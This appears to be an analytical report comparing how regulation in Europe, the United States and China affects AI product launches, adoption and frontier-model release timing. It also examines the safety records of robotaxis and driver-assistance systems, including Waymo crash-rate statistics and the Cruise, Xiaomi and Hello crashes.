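The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they can't directly explain Mistral's position that May. Older rules or the expectation of new ones may have discouraged investors. Separating that effect from the shortage of capital would require evidence about investments that never happened, so neither side in the argument over European regulation has a convincing estimate of the effect.

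### Products that reached Europe late

Regulation has a much more visible effect on when Europeans can use a finished product. The delays below are measured from the first American launch, even if that was a limited trial.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Delay | Law at issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy law (GDPR) |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy law |
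| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Withheld by licence | No launch date | Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment; press reports pointed to privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

Companies have an interest in blaming the law for delays, but in some cases there is evidence to check their claims against. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open certain features to competitors. It covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered Apple Intelligence to European Mac users in October 2024, five months before European iPhone users got it. That makes the law a believable cause of the delay, though Apple may also have hoped that frustrated customers would pressure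 the European Commission. With Bard, the Irish privacy regulator said publicly that Google had not yet supplied the assessment it needed.

None of these delays depended on the AI Act's duties for frontier models. The list contains only products that someone noticed were late, so it can't be used to estimate the average delay, and many models launch in Europe and the United States on the same day. Some of the waiting also protected users. Meta's assistant, for example, arrived in Europe without having been trained on European users' posts.

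Other systems cause delays too. The United States suspended Fable 5, and in China, Apple was still completing filings in 2026 to bring Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, well over a year after European iPhone users received it.

### The Italian ban and the privacy law

On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose.

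*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, covers more than 36,000 users and gives a different result. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier paper's result therefore shouldn't be used as a general estimate of the effects of banning AI. Both papers measure the effects of suddenly losing a 2023 chatbot that some people could still reach by other means. A permanent rule that developers can plan for could have different effects, as could losing a modern agent that does a day's work.

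Research on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, covers a longer period. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that the long-run benefit to users would fall by about a third.

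The timing is striking, but the law affected apps sold worldwide, which left no clean comparison group, and Google was changing its own store rules in the same years. A missing app is also a loss only if people would have valued it. The researchers respond that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. This argument applies to small companies building products on AI models, but less well to frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train.

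### Adoption, trust and price

The Commission argues that good rules build trust, which should speed up adoption, but if EU rules seriously deterred people from using AI, European adoption should be low. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 44% of people in France and 42% in Spain used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. The estimates are based on Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for people who use other companies' devices, so they are less reliable for countries where Microsoft has a small market share. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.

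These figures count anyone who uses a chatbot, however rarely. Businesses make heavier demands, and Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The rate was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Both countries apply the same AI Act and GDPR, so most of that difference must come from other things, such as wealth, skills and types of business.

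High use in France is evidence against the claim that EU law keeps people away from AI, but many French users may know nothing about the law, so their use isn't evidence that it attracts them. Surveying companies before and after a rule took effect about why they had adopted or rejected AI would test the trust argument more directly.

Price also affects adoption, but the low per-token prices of Chinese models do not necessarily make them less expensive to use. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists Zhipu's August 2026 model at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with a median of $10 for similar models. However, GLM-5.3 used 170 million output tokens to complete the firm's tests, while the median was 72 million. At those prices, the output would cost about $750 for GLM-5.3 and $720 for a model at both medians. For that similar cost, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the firm's index, compared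 with a median of 35.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found the Chinese model cheaper than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### When a lead reaches the public

A developer can be first in research but release its models slowly. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it in April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. Kimi K3 followed 37 days later. The American lead was therefore about three and a half months longer when measured from Anthropic's internal use than from public release.

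Safety work can lengthen that interval. scaling01 thinks that American companies test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, so release dates could understate the American lead by about another month. The race model assumes that safety work slows developers, but here it delays release and needn't slow research by the same amount.

Political intervention had a larger effect for a short time. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, while the Trump administration was still debating how to let Fable 5 back on sale, as Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. American research was ahead throughout those weeks, but a programmer in Paris or Chicago could download the Chinese model and couldn't buy Anthropic's best one.

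## Driver assistance and self-driving cars in China, the United States and Europe

Cars offer evidence of how often an AI product hurts people, which benchmark scores and release dates don't show. Driving errors cause crashes, police and insurers record many of those crashes, and some companies publish how far their cars have driven.

The rules distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. With driver assistance (Level 2 on the engineers' scale), the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name. With automated driving, the system drives and monitors the road while it is switched on. A Level 3 car may alert the person at the wheel to take over. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself, and drives itself only under set conditions, such as on certain streets or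 in certain weather. Robotaxis are taxis designed for Level 4, though some still carry a human monitor.

### How a car reaches the road

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets those standards but doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. It can investigate afterwards and require a recall, which for a software fault often means an update over the internet. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. California requires separate permits for testing and for carrying passengers, while Arizona requires much less.

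Federal scrutiny of self-driving cars in the United States can come late, as it did with Tesla's Cybercab. The car lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal that cars typically must have (NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*, 2026). NHTSA began to review the data behind Tesla's self-certification only once the car was on the streets (Holt, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*, 2026).

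In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. A national authority tests the design and checks how the company manages safety, and its approval is valid in every member state. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles limited each manufacturer to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. Member states still decide where these vehicles may carry passengers.

China approves both vehicles and where they may operate. The industry ministry must admit a model to the market, and in December 2025 it approved the first two Level 3 models for designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxi companies get permits from cities, usually in stages, and Shenzhen sorts its roads into tiers for these permits, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). In Hangzhou, the ride-hailing company CaoCao began tests in July 2026 with no staff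 in the car, but the cars accept rides only from designated stations, according to Monika's *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (2026).

| | China | United States | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sale | Industry ministry admits the model | Manufacturer certifies it | National authority approves the type for the whole EU |
| Before driverless service | City permits, usually in stages | State rules, from light to strict | Type approval and national permission |
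| Crash reports on automated driving | No known public national register | Companies report to NHTSA, which publishes the data | No known public EU register |

Despite all these permits, China had no mandatory national safety standard for automated driving when the companies in this section put their cars on the road. On 4 August 2026 it announced mandatory standards, the country's first according to Zhang's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They take effect on 1 July 2027 and require an override that switches the system off, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

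Driverless services are already large in the United States and China. By June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, had driven more than 240 million driverless kilometres (about 149 million miles), according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Europe is mostly still testing self-driving cars. Baidu and its American partner Lyft began trials in London in July with safety staff in the cars. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that they hope to carry the public in 2027 if regulators agree. Britain has left the EU, so this trial wouldn't test the EU's approval system.

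### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

Waymo publishes the most useful safety data of any operator. The table covers its driverless miles to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo gives.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
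| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. It counts a crash if anyone inside or outside the car was hurt, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

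The correction for unreported crashes accounts for little of the gap. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found an 80% lower injury rate, and the company has since driven about 38 times as far.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for recent models with modern safety features, so having newer cars doesn't explain Waymo's advantage.

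The human benchmark is more open to criticism. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day with the mileage data, and the cities where it operates get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. Waymo's own staff did much of this research, although anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

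A low injury rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record reports in *NHTSA opened a recall query* that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents don't appear in the injury rate.

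### From crashes and miles to a rate

The injury rate in the table is a simple division:

183 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 crashes per million miles

The number of crashes would vary by chance even if the cars and streets stayed the same. If crashes happen independently, the standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root, here 13.5. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations, which gives a range of 183 ± 27 crashes, or 0.58 to 0.77 per million miles. The human rate of 3.77 is far above this range.

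This shortcut doesn't work for the three serious crashes because it would give a lower limit below zero. An exact calculation gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the human rate. Neither range accounts for errors in the human benchmark.

A few months of testing without a crash is weak evidence of safety. When a company has had no crashes, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit of the 95% range for its crash rate at about 3 divided by the distance driven. After 500,000 miles without an injury crash, a new operator's true rate could still be as high as 6 per million miles, which is higher than the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities. The operator would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was lower than theirs, and about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to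 show the same for serious injuries.

### Tesla's weaker evidence

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA by February 2026, about eight months after it began. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that the service started with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors, then grew slowly. A crash rate can't be calculated without the service's mileage.

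*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American automated vehicles had 5.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2025. To match that average, Tesla's cars would have had to drive about 2.6 million miles over the eight months, which would take an average of 72 cars driving 150 miles a day each. Tesla probably did worse than the average, but the comparison is rough because the daily mileage is a guess and the average mostly reflects Waymo's more mature service.

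Later reports show that human error remains a risk after the person is removed from the car. Writing in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July, Walford (2026) described four more Tesla crash reports, including one that Tesla classified as a collision involving a remote operator.

Tesla has data from many miles of assisted driving but compares them with a poor baseline. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot system on, and an American average of one per 702,000 miles. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average car. The supervising driver also prevents some crashes, so the Autopilot figure measures the car and driver together.

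NHTSA linked driver misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate.

### Missing rates in China and Europe

Baidu publishes how far its robotaxis have driven, but there is no matching public count of injury crashes, so outsiders can't calculate its injury crash rate. A robotaxi run by Hello, a Chinese bike-sharing company, injured two people, but Hello's mileage isn't public, so its rate can't be calculated either. Europe has too little driverless traffic for a useful estimate, and there appears to be no published count of crashes and miles like Waymo's.

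Even complete Chinese crash data would need to be compared with local human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with two injury crashes per million miles would therefore be far below the human rate in San Francisco and slightly above it in Phoenix. London would also need its own benchmark, because British roads have fewer than half as many deaths per mile as American roads.

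On 31 March 2026, around 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The police suspected a system fault. This was Baidu's worst known failure, but it wouldn't have changed an injury rate because nobody was hurt.

The authorities then barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting pilots or entering new cities, DigiconAsia reports. By late July the government was issuing permits again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. City officials had promised to publish what they found, but by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the remedy.

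### Cruise, Xiaomi and Hello

Three earlier crashes show how each system responds when people do get hurt.

| | Cruise | Xiaomi | Hello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date and place | 2 October 2023, San Francisco | 29 March 2025, Anhui province | 6 December 2025, Zhuzhou, Hunan province |
| System | Driverless robotaxi | Driver assistance | Robotaxi on trial |
| Harm | One pedestrian badly injured | Three people in the car killed | Two pedestrians in intensive care |
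| Main official response | State suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days | Ministry summoned carmakers after 18 days | Officials reportedly asked all operators for reports within about 3 days |
| Correction | Recall of 950 cars in November 2023 | Recall of about 117,000 cars after almost 6 months | Service in Zhuzhou still suspended in May 2026 |

In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Less than two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours. The state suspended Cruise's permits, citing both the danger and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country.

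Federal regulators later fined the company $1.5 million over its crash reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Caixin, *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash*, 2025). It cited growing competition and the cost of expansion, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

The Xiaomi crash involved an SU7 sedan with its highway assistance on. By Xiaomi's account, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h within a few seconds of the warning. At 116 km/h a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, so a driver who has stopped paying close attention has little room to react.

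The industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate their systems in advertising or test unfinished features on customers, and it tightened control of software updates. In September 2025 it proposed a mandatory standard for driver assistance. Xiaomi recalled the cars the same month because the software might not recognise or handle some extreme situations well enough.

Demand for Xiaomi's cars stayed strong after the deaths. In June, three months later and well before the recall, the company took 289,000 orders for its next model, the YU7, within an hour.

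Hello entered the robotaxi business only in June 2025 and began trials in Zhuzhou in August. Zhou and Lin report in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that a passenger said her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle on 28 November and kept driving for about 200 metres. Eight days later, one of the company's cars hit two people near a pedestrian crossing and trapped one of them underneath.

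Hello's customer service told Zhou and Lin that the company had suspended the service, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) attributes the suspension to the authorities. Other operators were ordered to submit reports, according to *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025). Police commissioned technical tests of the car, but no public finding on the cause or on fault is known.

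One possible cause is cost-cutting. Sun (2026), in *A Cornered Beast*, reports that a single unnamed supplier told the business outlet TMTPost that Hello had fitted too few sensors low on the car to save money. Hello didn't respond to the outlet's questions.

The crash didn't deter investors. Hello's robotaxi business raised about $100 million in September 2026 at a valuation of almost $3 billion, and had built more than 100 of its own cars, TechNode's *Hello Robotaxi raises about $100 million at nearly $3 billion valuation* (2026) reports. A state-owned Shanghai investment company led the round. Hunan also still allows robotaxi testing. On 1 December 2026 the robotaxi company Pony.ai announced permits to test in Changsha, the provincial capital, according to Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*.

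### Approval, liability and competition

These crashes happened despite advance approval. Cruise and Hello both had permission to be on the road, and Xiaomi's car had passed the checks China requires before sale. Approval did limit how many people were exposed to Hello's system, because its licence covered only certain roads in Hunan, according to All About Industries. Such a limit is useful when nobody yet knows how good a system is.

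A rule that keeps self-driving cars off the road can lead to more injuries if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars were in 183 injury crashes, and the company estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. Banning the cars would therefore have led to about 841 more injury crashes, assuming people had driven those miles themselves. The same ban on a worse operator could have saved lives. Europe's lack of robotaxi crashes is mostly due to its lack of robotaxis, so it isn't evidence that type approval produces better ones.

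The strictness of American state permits also explains little of Waymo's injury crash rate. The company has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, under California's demanding rules, and 0.56 in Phoenix, under Arizona's light ones. But Waymo uses much the same technology in both cities, so passengers in Phoenix may benefit from work that California required.

Liability cases have moved slowly. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash from 2019, and a manufacturer can sell several generations of software in that time. China's traffic rules are still based on the assumption that a human driver is liable. A lawyer told Zhou and Lin that Hello's platform would have to pay if police found its car at fault, but that proving a technology supplier had knowingly used a defective system would require internal data that victims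 can rarely get. The Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, which bases liability on fault, doesn't remove that difficulty.

Competition created incentives both for and against safety. Waymo has a commercial reason to publish its data because the results make it look good. Hello wanted more than 50,000 robotaxis on the road in 2027, which left it little time to test. Buyers and investors quickly returned to Xiaomi and Hello after serious crashes, so the commercial damage from such a crash can be brief.

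The China Media Project sees Hello's crash as a sign that growth takes priority over safety in China, and links it to the government's targets for AI adoption. The haste supports that reading, but the official response fits it less well, because the government froze the whole industry's expansion in April 2026 after a failure that injured nobody. Chinese officials seem willing to sacrifice growth once a failure is visible, but they publish little that would help other companies avoid the next one.

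Differences between companies are easier to see than differences between systems of control. Cruise and Waymo operated in the same city under the same regulators, yet Cruise collapsed while Waymo expanded. Regulation's clearest contribution was the US federal order to report crashes. Without it, outsiders could not check Waymo's crash rate or count Tesla's crashes, and the United States, the country best known for leaving AI to the market, would have much weaker evidence about its cars.

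### How far the lessons reach

Safety is harder to measure for general-purpose AI models than for cars. A car has one main task, its safety record can be compared with that of human drivers, and an injured pedestrian is hard to overlook. A chatbot does thousands of tasks, and someone who follows its bad medical advice may never connect the harm to the model. There is also no obvious equivalent of miles driven for measuring how much a model is used. Developers could report serious failures per million agent tasks, but those tasks can range from renaming a file to running a company's accounts for a week.

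A clean record can prove little about rare disasters. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three billion tasks without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes one less than once in a billion tasks. After 271 million miles, Waymo still considers its data insufficient for a separate conclusion about deaths. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but criminals search for requests that make a model fail and can share the ones that work.

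Staged release transfers better from cars to AI agents. A developer can limit a new agent to a few customers and simple permissions, much as Hangzhou limits CaoCao to certain stations, and expand as the evidence improves. The Wuhan failure shows the risk of expanding too fast: one fault stopped about 100 cars at once, and a popular model can fail for millions of users on the same day.

Waymo can carry out a recall by updating its whole fleet, and NHTSA can then check whether the school-bus incidents stop. Developers can recall an AI model this way only if it stays on their servers, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the faulty version.
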